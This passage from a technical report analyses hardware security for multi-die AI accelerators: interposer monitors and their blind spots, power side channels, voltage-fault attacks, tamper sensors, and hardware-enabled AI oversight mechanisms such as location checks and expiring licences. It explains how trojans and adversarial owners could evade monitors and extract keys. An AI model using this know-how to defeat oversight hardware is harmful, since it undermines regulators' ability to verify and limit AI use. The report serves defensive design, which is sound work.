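The defence requires trust in whoever designs, makes and assembles the interposer, instead of in the chiplet makers. Nabeel and colleagues argue that this is realistic because older factories can make the interposer, and they suggest government agencies that buy small numbers of chiplets on the open market as likely users. A commercial firm that ships accelerators in large volumes may find it harder to arrange a trusted packaging house.

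The package's safety also depends on whoever writes the access policies. In the 2021 design, a secure operating system on the interposer sets the permissions, but Chacon and colleagues leave its development to others. A mistake in that system could give a malicious die access without any message looking wrong. Nabeel and colleagues assume a trustworthy user and exclude physical attacks, so their design does not protect against an accelerator's owner.

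A malicious die can expose shared data even when permissions are set correctly. The two compute dies need access to much of the same memory, and the input/output die must read the results. A trojan in a compute die could hide stolen weights in results it is allowed to send. Monitors also cannot detect a die that spies through the shared power supply, because it does so without sending messages.

Wrong calculations get past the monitors for a similar reason. If a compute die multiplies two numbers incorrectly and writes the answer to its own memory, the sender, address and type of access are all valid. Nabeel and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation on several cores and taking a majority vote. Running three copies roughly triples the computation, and the vote fails if the dies share a design and the same trojan corrupts all three answers in the same way.

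Encryption can also conflict with monitoring. If two dies encrypt their messages so that only they can read the contents, the interposer can't check the data for a restricted value. It can still check addresses if the dies leave them readable, as PCIe's encryption does with routing information.

Finally, the monitors work only on traffic that passes through them. In Park and colleagues' layout, direct links between processor dies and their cache dies bypass the monitored network. Passive interposers and silicon bridges that contain only wires have no logic to monitor traffic, and Tashdid and colleagues report that most package interposers still use fixed metal wiring.

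In AMD's newest accelerator, the cache dies beneath the compute dies could in principle hold similar monitors. AMD would then have to trust the foundry that makes the cache dies, and traffic that doesn't cross them would need separate checks.

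## Can one die spy on or disrupt another through shared power?

An interposer's monitors check the messages between dies, but dies also affect one another through their shared power supply. When one die works harder, the voltage at the others drops slightly, and they can measure the drop. Researchers have used this effect to send data between the dies of a commercial FPGA. Stealing a secret from a die that isn't cooperating is much harder, and the most detailed study of such an attack inside a package is a simulation. A large enough voltage drop can also make a processor skip a security check.

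### How dies share a power supply

A voltage regulator on the circuit board supplies the example accelerator with current at less than one volt. The current flows through the board, substrate and interposer before dividing among the dies. *Reading Between the Dies*, by Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer, describes this arrangement in the same three-die FPGA that Deric and colleagues later probed with a laser microscope.

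The shared wiring has a small resistance $R$ and inductance $L$. When a die's current $I$ rises, the voltage that reaches its neighbours falls by

$$\Delta V = R\,\Delta I + L\,\frac{dI}{dt}$$

The first term depends on how much the current rises and the second on how quickly. Suppose $R$ is 20 millionths of an ohm. A compute die that suddenly draws 100 more amperes would lower the voltage by 2 millivolts through resistance alone. An encryption circuit whose current varies by 10 milliamperes would change it by only 0.2 microvolts, ten thousand times less. Capacitors near the dies hide part of even that small change by supplying short bursts of current.

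### A sensor made of ordinary logic

Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage, so a die can measure its supply by timing its own circuits. It can count the cycles of a ring oscillator, which some PUFs and ageing sensors also use. It can also use a time-to-digital converter, which sends a signal down a chain of identical gates and records how many gates the signal has passed when the clock ticks. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) lists these converters among the sensors that need no physical access to the victim.

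Giechaskiel and colleagues convert an oscillator's counts into a delay. If it completes $C_0$ cycles at normal voltage and $C_1$ at reduced voltage, each over $n$ ticks of a clock with frequency $f$, the delay around the loop has grown by

$$\Delta d = \frac{n}{2f}\left(\frac{1}{C_1} - \frac{1}{C_0}\right)$$

On one of the Amazon-hosted chips tested, the counts ranged from about 1,060 to 1,070 over 128 ticks of a 125-megahertz clock. A fall from 1,066 to 1,062 means the loop has slowed by 1.8 picoseconds, or about 0.4%.

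Such sensors are easy to disguise, so an integrator who inspects designs for them might miss them. Amazon bans simple ring oscillators from its rented FPGAs, but Giechaskiel and colleagues got around the ban by adding a storage element to the loop. *Stealthy Logic Misuse for Power Analysis Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGAs* reports recovering an AES key with circuits that look harmless. *SideLine* (2020) proposes using delay lines that ordinary chips already contain, for example in their memory controllers. Die-to-die links also need adjustable delays, so a malicious die might not need to add any suspicious hardware.

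### Working out a key from power measurements

Differential power analysis recovers a secret key by comparing many recordings of a circuit's power use over time, called traces, with the power use predicted for each possible value of a small part of the key.

AES first combines each byte of the message, $x$, with a byte of the key, $k$, using exclusive-or. It then looks up the result in a fixed public table, the S-box, which gives another byte. The attacker assumes that the circuit draws more current when that byte contains more 1s. The number of 1s is its Hamming weight (HW), so the prediction for a guess $k^*$ is

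$$L(x, k^*) = \mathrm{HW}\big(\mathrm{SBox}(x \oplus k^*)\big)$$

Suppose the real key byte is 01010011 and the attacker has traces for two messages.

| Message byte | Prediction if the key byte is 01010011 | Prediction if the key byte is 00000000 |
|---|---|---|
| 00000000 | Six 1s (11101101) | Four 1s (01100011) |
| 01010011 | Four 1s (01100011) | Six 1s (11101101) |

If the first message draws more current, the first guess fits better. Two noisy traces are weak evidence, so the attacker collects many and calculates how strongly the predictions for each of the 256 guesses correlate with the measured current. The right guess should have the strongest correlation. Repeating this for all 16 bytes of a 128-bit key means testing 4,096 guesses instead of $2^{128}$ possible keys.

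The number of traces an attacker needs depends on how much of the variation in the measurements comes from the targeted byte. A common rule of thumb is about $28/\rho^2$ traces, where $\rho$ is the correlation for the right guess. A correlation of 0.1 therefore requires about 2,800 traces, and 0.01 requires about 280,000.

The attacker must also know the messages or their encrypted versions. In the example accelerator, the input/output die handles encrypted traffic and could compare it with its own voltage readings. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* adds that attackers can need fewer traces if they first study a similar device, which an owner with spare accelerators could easily do.

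### Evidence from boards and FPGAs

Even separate circuit boards can affect each other if they share a power supply unit. In *Cross-board Power-Based FPGA, CPU, and GPU Covert Channels*, Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer send signals to an FPGA from another FPGA, a CPU and a GPU. In these covert channels, the sender deliberately varies its power use so the receiver can read a message. A side-channel attack is harder because the victim is not trying to send anything.

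Side-channel attacks also work over short distances. In *An Inside Job* (2018), Schellenberg, Gnad and colleagues designed sensors that measure power use from within an FPGA. The same group then attacked a separate chip on the same board. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) reports that this works as long as the two FPGAs share the board's power supply. Dies in a package are closer together than chips on a board, but an AI accelerator also has far more unrelated activity to hide the signal than a test board does.

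The best hardware evidence that one die can signal another through shared power comes from *Reading Between the Dies*. In 2019, Giechaskiel and colleagues tested five FPGAs, one on their own board and four in the Amazon and Huawei clouds. The sending die had 8 or 12 groups of 500 oscillators, used only to draw current. To send a bit, it turned them off for one measurement period and on for the next, or the reverse. Another die read the bit by comparing the speed of its own oscillators in the two periods. This method carried 488 to 1,170 kilobits a second, with more than 99.9% of the bits correct.

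The highest reported rate, 4.6 megabits a second at 97.6% accuracy, came from the researchers' own board. They used 2,000 oscillators per group and sent four bits per signal by varying how many groups were on. The channel is about as fast as GETXspy, which uses cache coherence messages, but coherence checkers cannot block it because it sends no such messages.

The sender has to draw a lot of current. With 100 oscillators per group, just over 75% of the bits were correct, compared with more than 97% at 250. The tests assumed that the two dies were already synchronised and did not include interference from other users. Still, an accelerator's compute die can vary its current far more than a few thousand oscillators can. A trojan there could send a stolen key to another malicious die even if the interposer blocked all messages between them.

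*ChipletQuake* goes further and says that power side channels have been effective at extracting information from adjacent chiplets. However, Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026) write in *Spying Across Chiplets* that earlier chiplet studies did not explicitly demonstrate one chiplet spying on another in the same package. Both statements can be true if *ChipletQuake* counts covert channels, such as the one between FPGA dies, as information extraction.

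### A simulated spy in the same package

Di Natale and colleagues tried to fill this gap in May 2026. They asked whether a chiplet that communicates by radio or another contactless method could use its antenna to pick up a neighbouring chiplet's activity. The signal they studied travels through the electric and magnetic fields around the neighbour's power line, so the two chiplets need not share a power supply.

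The first test was a circuit simulation of a single S-box on a 130-nanometre process, many generations older than the processes used for current accelerators. The simulation was run once for each of the 256 possible input bytes, and the supply current was recorded each time. Differential power analysis of these 256 traces clearly identified the key byte.

Next they simulated the fields between two chiplets 20 micrometres apart. The victim's power line was one millimetre long, and the spy had either a small metal plate or a parallel metal line. The plate responded mainly to changes in the current, so the researchers added up its readings over time to reconstruct the current's shape, and the analysis again found the key byte. With the parallel line, they could find the byte without reconstruction, but only from the last part of the trace, when the S-box output changed.

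The simulated victim ran nothing else that could hide the signal. A real AES circuit may process 16 bytes at once, next to logic that draws hundreds of amperes. Di Natale and colleagues also list simplifications in the materials, the power wiring and the probe. Their model has no decoupling capacitors, which designers add partly to prevent such leaks. They write that the field simulations prove only that some signal can leak, and they urge caution about its strength and quality. Their conclusion that the study "confirms the practicality" of the attack is therefore too strong.

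The study matters most for packages with a radio chiplet, which current AI accelerators do not need. Researchers have proposed wireless links between chiplets, and an integrator that adopted them would have to test this risk on real hardware.

### How a voltage drop can skip a check

A processor's registers save the output of its logic at every tick of the clock. The logic must finish in time, which requires

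$$d(V) + s \le T$$

Here $d(V)$ is the delay of the slowest path, which increases as the voltage $V$ falls, $s$ is the time a register needs to save a value, and $T$ is the time between clock ticks. At 2 gigahertz, $T$ is 500 picoseconds. If $d(V) + s$ is normally 450 picoseconds, a 12% slowdown raises it to 504, and the register may save an old or wrong value.

When a boot ROM compares a firmware signature with the expected result, an error in the comparison or in the address of the next instruction could make it continue as if the signature were valid. Most disturbances have no effect or crash the processor, so an attacker usually needs many attempts.

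An owner can disturb the voltage through the package's power connections without opening the package. This makes voltage faults more practical than ion beams or optical probing for attacking many accelerators.

### Attacks on AMD's secure processor

The AMD Secure Processor is a small processor inside AMD's larger chips that acts as their root of trust. TechRadar reports three successful voltage attacks on AMD chips, along with AMD's response to a different kind of fault attack in September 2026.

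| Year | Target | Result | AMD's reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Secure Processor in EPYC server chips | TU Berlin researchers extracted keys | None reported |
| 2023 | AMD's firmware TPM, which stores keys for a computer's software | A team from the same university broke it | AMD was developing new hardware protections for future products |
| 2025 | Ryzen 8600G, a newer desktop chip | Researchers extended the technique to it | Voltage faults are outside the threat model for the affected products |
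| 2026 | Servers with DDR5 memory | Researchers interfered with protected memory | Outside the threat model, with no fix planned |

TechRadar gives no costs for the three voltage attacks. The attacks matter because AMD's root of trust is part of the main chip, the arrangement CHIPS Alliance favours. This arrangement does not prevent voltage faults, because the chip still gets its power from outside.

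Judging by its date and target, the 2026 attack is almost certainly DDRop, the memory board built by De Meulemeester and colleagues. It causes errors on the memory connection, not in the power supply. On Intel's TDX, it can also switch another customer's protected virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory, but only under Intel's default integrity setting. The $159 cost covers parts for one unit in a batch of ten and excludes research and assembly labour. SC Media reports a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP.

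An attacker who uses a fault to extract a permanent key needs to succeed only once per device. But if the fault only skips a firmware check, the attacker may have to repeat it every time the device starts, which would be a serious inconvenience across 10,000 accelerators.

### Can one die cause a fault in another?

A malicious die could try to disturb its neighbours by abruptly changing how much current it draws. Giechaskiel and colleagues cite attacks in which one part of an FPGA's logic crashed the chip, biased its random number generator or caused errors that revealed a key. These attacks show that the mechanism works within one FPGA, but not that it works between the dies of an accelerator.

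In the covert-channel experiment, turning on thousands of oscillators on one die slowed those on another by a few picoseconds, or roughly 1% of the delay around the loop. The example processor above would make an error only after a 12% slowdown. A large compute die can change its current much more than the oscillators did, but engineers also design its power supply for large changes, so the FPGA results don't show whether such a die could disrupt a security chiplet. To find out, an integrator would have to measure the voltage at the security chiplet during the most abrupt workload the compute dies can produce.

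A die might be able to cause faults in another by commanding the regulator to lower the voltage, without disturbing the supply directly. Processors routinely adjust their voltage and speed to save energy, and Knechtel and colleagues list misuse of this function as an indirect way to cause faults. In a multi-die package, one die may control the voltage of several others. The security chiplet should therefore reject voltage commands from other dies or have a regulator with a fixed output.

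### Which defences help?

| Defence | Effect on key theft | Effect on covert channels | Effect on faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regulators | Weaken the signal | Weaken the signal | Weaken disturbances from other dies |
| Glitch detectors | None | None | Catch some disturbances |
| Masking | Makes analysis much harder | None | None |
| Added noise | Increases the number of traces needed | Slows the channel | None |
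| Greater distance between dies | Small if they share a supply | Small | Uncertain |

Separate regulators address the cause most directly. Giechaskiel and colleagues recommend independent power supplies for the dies, though they expect heavy performance and energy penalties. If a regulator reduces the victim's signal to a tenth without reducing the noise, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many traces. But regulators in one package may draw on the same input supply, and data-dependent variations can cross from one voltage domain to another. Separate regulators also would not block the field coupling in *Spying Across Chiplets*.

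Knechtel and colleagues report that putting the regulators in an active interposer reduces the largest voltage drop by 73.7%. That figure describes how steady the supply is under a normal load, not how much of one die's signal still reaches another.

The location of the security chiplet's regulator matters as much as whether other dies share it. A dedicated regulator on the circuit board would protect the chiplet from its neighbours, but the owner could then disturb the chiplet's separate power connection without upsetting the compute dies. A regulator inside the package reduces this exposure because an attacker can reach only its input.

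Glitch detectors sense sudden voltage changes and can reset the processor before it acts on a wrong value. They need careful tuning in an accelerator, because ordinary AI work also causes large swings in current, and false alarms would keep interrupting that work. AMD's newest detectors also cover simultaneous disturbances to two supply voltages.

Repeating a critical check also helps. If a disturbance defeats a check once in a thousand attempts, and a second check at an unpredictable time is equally hard to defeat, the attacker gets past both about once in a million attempts. At ten attempts a second, the average time to succeed rises from under two minutes to about 28 hours. Limiting failed starts would lengthen it further.

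Masking with random bits, which Deric and colleagues proposed for die-to-die links, also works against power analysis. The attacker can no longer predict the Hamming weight of the masked byte, so the simple comparison fails. Combining measurements of the masked byte and the mask can still reveal the key, but this usually takes many more traces. Masking an S-box takes more circuitry than masking a link, because the circuit must look up the right answer without removing the mask. Knechtel and colleagues describe NetlistWhisperer, which uses language models to predict where a circuit will leak and add masking there.

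Added noise is easier to fit to an existing design but uses more power. *SHIELD* (2023) describes an FPGA defence that increases power use when the victim is drawing little. In a test with a 1,024-bit RSA key, it made the power traces more alike than random noise did. The example accelerator's compute dies could generate strong noise by running meaningless calculations while the security chiplet uses its keys. But an owner who controls the compute dies' firmware could turn that noise off, so the security chiplet needs its own protection.

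Separating dies gives little protection when they share a power supply. In the FPGA tests, the signal was weaker between non-adjacent dies, but accuracy stayed above 99.9%. Placement matters more for field coupling, which fades quickly with distance, so an integrator using a radio chiplet should place it well away from the security chiplet.

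## Can the package itself detect that it has been opened?

An owner who wants to read the example accelerator's links with a laser microscope first has to take off the lid. If the package detected this, it could erase its keys before the owner found anything. Banks and governments already use hardware security modules (HSMs), small security computers that erase their keys when they detect that they have been opened. An AI accelerator is harder to protect because it produces over a kilowatt of heat and technicians service it for years.

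A tamper-evident seal is much simpler, but it only helps if an honest person inspects it afterwards. If the owner is the adversary, they can open the package, use what is inside and never show anyone the broken seal. Hardware that has to resist attacks by its owner therefore needs to be tamper-responsive.

### Meshes of thin wire

An active mesh is a long, thin conductor that winds back and forth over the protected area. A circuit constantly measures the mesh's resistance, which rises sharply if someone cuts it. Some meshes also measure the capacitance between neighbouring lines, which changes when someone moves part of the mesh or brings metal close to it.

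The spacing of the lines determines the smallest hole that a mesh is certain to detect. If the lines are 0.1 millimetres wide and 0.1 millimetres apart, a narrow enough drill could pass between them, but a hole 0.3 millimetres wide always cuts at least one.

A skilled attacker could bypass part of the conductor with another wire, so the circuit also has to detect small changes in resistance. If a bypass shortens a ten-metre copper conductor by five centimetres, the resistance falls by 0.5%, about as much as if the copper had cooled by a little over one degree. To tell a bypass from a temperature change, the circuit can compare two conductors that run side by side, and so have the same temperature, and raise the alarm only when their resistances differ.

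In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) give IBM's 4767, an HSM on a plug-in card, as an example of this kind of protection. The card combines a mesh with voltage and temperature sensors. They note that IBM's manufacturing process has many intricate steps and needs intensive quality control, and that a mesh cannot be resealed once opened.

A mesh in a chip's top wiring layers protects only the front of the die, and optical probing works from the back. In 2017, the French institute CEA-Leti presented a shield for the back, which TechRadar describes as a winding metal track between layers of polymer. TechRadar also cites researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, who wrote in 2024 that defences of this type are highly effective but expensive and highly customised.

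### A cover that contains the key

An ordinary mesh protects a stored key, so the device has to erase that key when someone breaks in. Staat and colleagues describe a cover by Immler and co-authors that works as a PUF instead. Manufacturing variation makes the mesh's capacitances slightly different in each cover, and the device derives its key from them. If the device encrypts its firmware under this key, it can't start after someone damages the cover, because it derives the wrong key.

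A PUF needs error correction to handle noise, but this correction also hides some damage, so a cover that tolerates large temperature swings may also fail to detect a larger hole.

The damage also has to change many bits of the key. If a small hole changed only three bits of a 128-bit key, an attacker who read the damaged key could recover the original by trying about 341,000 combinations. The device should therefore also check every line for breaks, and derive no key if any line is broken.

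### A radio inside the server

Staat and colleagues protect a whole metal case with two antennas. One sends radio waves and the other receives them after they have bounced around inside. A needle pushed into the case changes the reflections. For each frequency $k$, the system compares the received amplitude $a_k$ with the amplitude $b_k$ that it recorded when the case was intact:

$$d_k = 1 - \frac{2a_kb_k}{a_k^2+b_k^2} = \frac{(a_k-b_k)^2}{a_k^2+b_k^2}$$

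The result is 0 if the amplitudes are equal and approaches 1 if they are very different. If the amplitude falls by half, the result is 0.2. The system averages $d_k$ over the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

The researchers built a robot that lowered needles through holes in an enclosure's lid. They used it first on an empty aluminium box and then on a running Dell server. The server test lasted ten days, with the processors switching between idle and full load. Before it started, the researchers recorded 300 normal readings and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most.

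| Test | Needle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empty box | 0.1 mm wide, 16 mm deep | Reliable detection |
| Running server, laboratory instrument | 1 mm wide, 40 mm deep | 114–116 of 117 positions detected |
| Running server, radio chips costing under $5 each | 1 mm wide, 40 mm deep | 90–108 of 117 positions detected |

The server tests produced no false alarms, but only because the researchers set the threshold afterwards, just high enough to avoid them. A product would need its threshold set before any attack. The 117 positions also exclude about 50 others that a needle could reach, nearly all in parts of the server that the antennas covered poorly.

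Detection was weak near the walls of the case, and the researchers did not test a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which might reflect less. The waves were 3 to 14 centimetres long, too long for a package only a few centimetres across. Staat and colleagues suggest that much shorter waves could detect finer changes. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) instead adds a surface with adjustable reflections, which lets the system measure the same case in different ways.

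### A fingerprint of the power supply

A power network's impedance, or its opposition to alternating current at each frequency, can also serve as a fingerprint. Every capacitor, solder joint and die on the supply contributes to this impedance. *ChipletQuake* explains that the voltage regulator and circuit board dominate it at low frequencies, while the interposer and dies dominate it at very high ones. A change that appears only at high frequencies therefore suggests that someone has altered something inside the package.

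To measure impedance from outside, an instrument sends a sine wave into the supply and records how much comes back. *Parasitic Circus* (2024), which applies the method to circuit boards, gives the conversion:

$$Z = Z_0\,\frac{1+S_{11}}{1-S_{11}}$$

$Z_0$ is the impedance of the instrument's cable, usually 50 ohms, and $S_{11}$ is the ratio of the reflected wave to the one sent. An $S_{11}$ of −0.96 corresponds to a supply impedance of about 1.02 ohms, and an $S_{11}$ of −0.95 to about 1.28 ohms.

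*Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik, 2023) uses such measurements to identify counterfeit and recycled chips already soldered to a board, without modifying the system. An inspector could check an accelerator this way, but the check would not detect an intrusion between visits. Detecting that requires a sensor inside the package. *ChipletQuake* builds one from a die's own digital logic. *PDNPulse* (2022), another board-level method, cites earlier work by Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik on sensing impedance from within a chip.

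An accelerator's supply impedance is so low that it is difficult to measure from outside. To keep the voltage within 50 millivolts when the current changes by 1,000 amperes, the impedance has to be about 50 millionths of an ohm. At that impedance, $S_{11}$ is −0.999998, and doubling the impedance would change it by only two millionths. Impedance is higher at the high frequencies where the dies dominate, which favours a sensor on the die. But the lid isn't part of the power network, so removing it may barely change the measurement. The method seems better suited to detecting a replaced die or an altered interposer.

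### Batteries, speed and the response

A monitor with a battery can react while the accelerator is switched off. Staat and colleagues' system needs a battery, and they treat any loss of power as a possible intrusion because someone could have tampered with the monitor while it was off. A flat battery therefore has the same effect as an attack. Immler's cover needs no battery, but an attacker can work on the switched-off device for as long as they like, so the cover is secure only if the damage they do to it can't be repaired.

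Detection speed matters most when the attacker has only a short distance to go. A broken mesh can trigger an alarm within microseconds. The laboratory radio averages ten readings of about 250 milliseconds each, which takes roughly 2.5 seconds. A needle moving at ten millimetres a second would travel 25 millimetres in that time. That delay might be acceptable in a server case nine centimetres high, but is far too long for a package with a lid a few millimetres thick.

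Once the alarm is triggered, the chip has to erase whatever data the attacker wants. Erasing a 256-bit key takes almost no time. Model weights in stacked memory take up far more space and are probably unencrypted. Overwriting 100 gigabytes at 20 terabytes a second would take 5 milliseconds, but only if the power stayed on and the memory controllers still worked.

| Response | Can the owner recover? | Best suited to |
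|---|---|---|
| Report the event | Yes, nothing stops working | Weak or ambiguous signals |
| Lock until an authorised party sends a signed release | Yes, after an inspection | Probable false alarms and repairs |
| Erase keys | Only if someone installs new ones | Protecting secrets |
| Blow fuses that disable the die | No | Preventing any further use |

Erasing keys does not stop an owner who only wants the computing power, unless the compute dies need those keys to work.

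Morin (2022), in *When is Cybersecurity Not Enough?*, recommends chips with many separate tamper signals, such as voltage and temperature limits, so that engineers can match the response to the risk. Morin works for Microchip, which sells such chips. *Why Anti-Tamper Sensors Matter*, from Rambus, also a vendor, suggests responding only when several sensors trigger. This reduces false alarms if the sensors misfire independently, but a knock or a sudden temperature change could trigger several at once. Requiring several sensors to trigger also misses more attacks. If two sensors each detect 95% of intrusions independently, only about 90% of intrusions will trigger both.

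### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices or components that store and use keys. Its physical requirements get stricter at each of its four levels.

| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Signs of tampering, such as broken seals |
| 3 | Detection of intrusion through covers and doors, followed by erasure of keys |
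| 4 | Detection over the whole enclosure, and protection against abnormal conditions and deliberate faults |

AMD's *Physical Security* explains that at level 4 a module must stay secure when someone forces it outside its normal operating range. This would counter many of the voltage attacks on AMD's secure processor.

Staat and colleagues describe two HSMs that show the difference between levels 3 and 4. Amazon's key-management HSM, at level 3, had a hard metal case and a switch that triggered erasure when someone removed the cover. IBM's 4767, at level 4, was enclosed on all sides by its mesh. Both were certified under the older FIPS 140-2. NIST, the US standards agency, set September 2026 as the end date for active certificates under that version, so a buyer now has to look in NIST's public database for a certificate under a newer version.

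Staat and colleagues knew of no publicly reported real-world attack that had defeated a state-of-the-art HSM. That is encouraging, but they note that manufacturers keep their designs secret, so outsiders have had little opportunity to test them. A certificate does not state how much an attack would cost, and it covers only what is inside the module's declared boundary. If the example accelerator's security chiplet were the certified module, its links to the compute dies would be outside that boundary.

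### AMD's protective die

On 12 November 2026, AMD announced Versal TR, a family of three chips that combine processor cores, AI circuits and reconfigurable logic with a tamper sensor inside the package. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reprints the announcement. AMD bonds a protective die full of sensors over the entire back of the main compute die. The chip will not start if someone tampers with or removes the protective die.

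Both dies contain active circuits, so the upper one can monitor its own condition. AMD has not published the sensor's design, but a patent application from Xilinx, the FPGA maker AMD now owns, describes one possible design. *Tamper sensor for 3-dimensional die stacking* (Lebuff, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) proposes small memory banks spread across almost the whole top die. The die below sends known patterns through vertical connections into chains of these banks and checks the output. A hole through a bank would break its chain or corrupt the pattern. The top die can also read the chains in both directions, which could help locate the damage. Nothing published shows that Versal TR uses this design.

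According to TechRadar, AMD's product page also lists "cryptographic binding" between the two dies, a term AMD has not explained. ilsoftware.it's *Chip AMD più sicuri* reports that AMD has not publicly described how the chip verifies the pairing. The strength of the protection depends on the verification method. An attacker could copy a plain identification number into a substitute die, but not the secret key needed to answer a fresh challenge. The protection would be strongest if the compute die's own keys depended on a secret in the protective die, because removing the protective die would then leave the compute die without its keys.

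Refusing to start is a weak response to tampering if the compute die still holds a key, because an attacker may be able to read the key while the chip is off, as in the 2018 laser attack on an FPGA. In its announcement, AMD mentions improvements to its key storage but doesn't say whether tampering erases the keys.

AMD expects first samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028, so nobody outside the company can test the claims yet. According to TechRadar, AMD says in a footnote that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified attacks. AMD refers readers to product documentation for the list of those attacks, but its public page does not link to that documentation. AMD's claim that this is the first FPGA-based device with built-in protection for the back rests on its own comparison with competitors.

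AMD is selling the chips for defence systems, financial technology, industrial equipment and data-centre networking. The largest performs 369 trillion eight-bit operations a second, about a fiftieth as many as Nvidia's Rubin. The announcement shows that a major chip firm considers a protective die practical to manufacture, but it is weaker evidence that one would work on a large accelerator.

### Cooling under a shield

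An accelerator's heat leaves through the back of its dies, the same surface that a shield has to cover. The temperature difference across a layer of thickness $t$ and area $A$ is

$$\Delta T = \frac{P\,t}{k\,A}$$

where $P$ is the power and $k$ describes how well the material conducts heat. Suppose 1,200 watts leave evenly through two compute dies with a total area of 16 square centimetres.

| Layer over the dies | Heat conduction, in watts per metre per degree | Temperature difference |
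|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm of polymer | 0.2 | 375°C |
| 0.1 mm of silicon | 120 | 0.6°C |
| 0.001 mm of bonding oxide | 1.4 | 0.5°C |

A flexible polymer cover is clearly impossible there, but a silicon die bonded with a thin oxide layer would raise the temperature by only about one degree. Real dies have hot spots, where the increase would be larger. Still, cooling requirements don't rule out AMD's approach on an accelerator.

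Shielding several dies is a bigger problem. A single protective die over both compute dies would have to exceed the reticle limit. Two smaller ones would leave a gap between them and not cover the memory stacks. Each compute die would also need vertical connections through it, which would take space from its circuits.

The integrator could instead protect only the security chiplet. If that chiplet produced one watt over 25 square millimetres, the same polymer layer would warm it by 20 degrees, which it could probably tolerate. The keys inside would be safer, but the wires to the compute dies would still be exposed, so the chiplet would have to encrypt its messages.

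No shield over the dies would detect a disturbance that enters through the power pins, so the package needs glitch detectors as well.

### Repairs look like intrusions

Technicians open servers to replace power supplies, pumps and failed boards, and a sensor that covers the whole case would raise an alarm each time. If they opened 5% of 100,000 cases in a year, repairs would cause 5,000 alarms. The radio system can take a new reference reading after a repair, which a mesh can't do. But an owner who is the adversary could open the case, attach a probe, and then request a new reading by claiming to have made a repair. Someone the owner doesn't control would have to inspect the server before approving the new reading.

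A sensor inside the package avoids most false alarms from maintenance, because technicians replace whole accelerators and don't open them in the data centre. They do remove the cold plate, the metal block that carries heat away from the lid, so the sensor must not treat that as an attack. The manufacturer's own failure analysis would still trigger the sensor. A firm investigating a failed accelerator would need a way to retire its keys before opening it.

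### False alarms among 100,000 accelerators

Even very reliable sensors produce many false alarms in a large fleet. If each accelerator averages one false alarm every $T$ years, a fleet of 100,000 has $100{,}000/T$ a year. Assume that each alarm permanently disables an accelerator worth $30,000 and that the owner replaces it.

| Average time between false alarms on one accelerator | False alarms a year | Hardware lost a year |
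|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100,000 | $3 billion |
| 100 years | 1,000 | $30 million |
| 10,000 years | 10 | $300,000 |

A test on a few devices cannot show that a sensor has a low enough false-alarm rate. Staat and colleagues' experiment ran on one server for ten days without a false alarm. Even if the researchers had fixed the threshold in advance, that result would be statistically compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 false alarms a day. At that rate, 100,000 servers would have 30,000 false alarms a day. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms on a device are on average at least 100 years apart, a manufacturer would need about 300 device-years without one, for example 1,200 accelerators running for three months.

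Frequent readings make the requirement stricter. One reading every 2.5 seconds comes to about 1.3 trillion a year across the fleet. For only ten of those to be false alarms, the false alarm rate must be below one in 100 billion. If the noise followed a bell curve and the readings were independent, the threshold would have to be almost seven standard deviations above the average, and a small intrusion might not change the reading enough to exceed it.

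A reversible lock avoids destroying good hardware, but someone has to inspect each locked accelerator before unlocking it. A thousand false alarms a year would require about three inspections a day. If real intrusions were rare, nearly all of these inspections would find no tampering, as with tests for rare bad dies.

A dishonest owner could also ruin 50 accelerators while learning to defeat the sensor, then report them all as false alarms. The extra 50 would stand out if ten false alarms a year were normal, but not if 1,000 were, because the yearly number would then vary by about 32 through chance alone.

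## What do proposals for AI oversight in hardware assume about the chip?

Protecting an accelerator against its owner makes sense only if the hardware does something the owner might want to stop. Researchers have proposed several such functions for AI oversight, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, which verify or limit how someone uses an AI chip. The security arguments for them work best when a processor has one die, because the function and the computing it oversees are then on the same piece of silicon.

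### Four mechanisms

Two reports from January 2024 set out early proposals for AI oversight in hardware. Gabriel Kulp and co-authors at the research organisation RAND wrote one, and Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers at the Center for a New American Security wrote the other. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes such mechanisms, writes that RAND proposed licences for a limited amount of processing and "fixed sets" that restrict which other chips a chip can communicate with. It says the other report's mechanisms are similar but would also require users to report processing data to manufacturers.

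| Mechanism | What it does | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Shows roughly where an accelerator is | The key that answers is in the accelerator that does the computing |
| Expiring licence | Stops the accelerator unless it receives a new signed licence | The owner cannot reset the counter, and the compute circuits obey it |
| Networking limit | Restricts which other chips can exchange data with the accelerator | A trusted circuit controls every external link |
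| Record of computation | Gives a signed summary of past work | The recorder sees the work or receives honest reports of it |

Location verification relies on the speed of light. In the method that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the accelerator, which answers with its authenticated identity. If the round trip takes time $t$ and $c$ is the speed of light, the distance is at most

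$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply after 12 milliseconds, the key must be within 1,800 kilometres, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. Computing the signature or relaying the message adds time, so it can only make the key seem farther away. An owner therefore cannot pass the check with the key in Shenzhen, but could leave the key in Kuala Lumpur and move everything else.

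An expiring licence is a signed message that names one accelerator and gives it an allowance, such as 90 days of operation. The security function counts down the allowance and stops the accelerator at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest manufacturers might be able to add expiring licences to existing accelerators through firmware. A regulator could then withhold renewal until auditors received evidence that past use had followed the rules.

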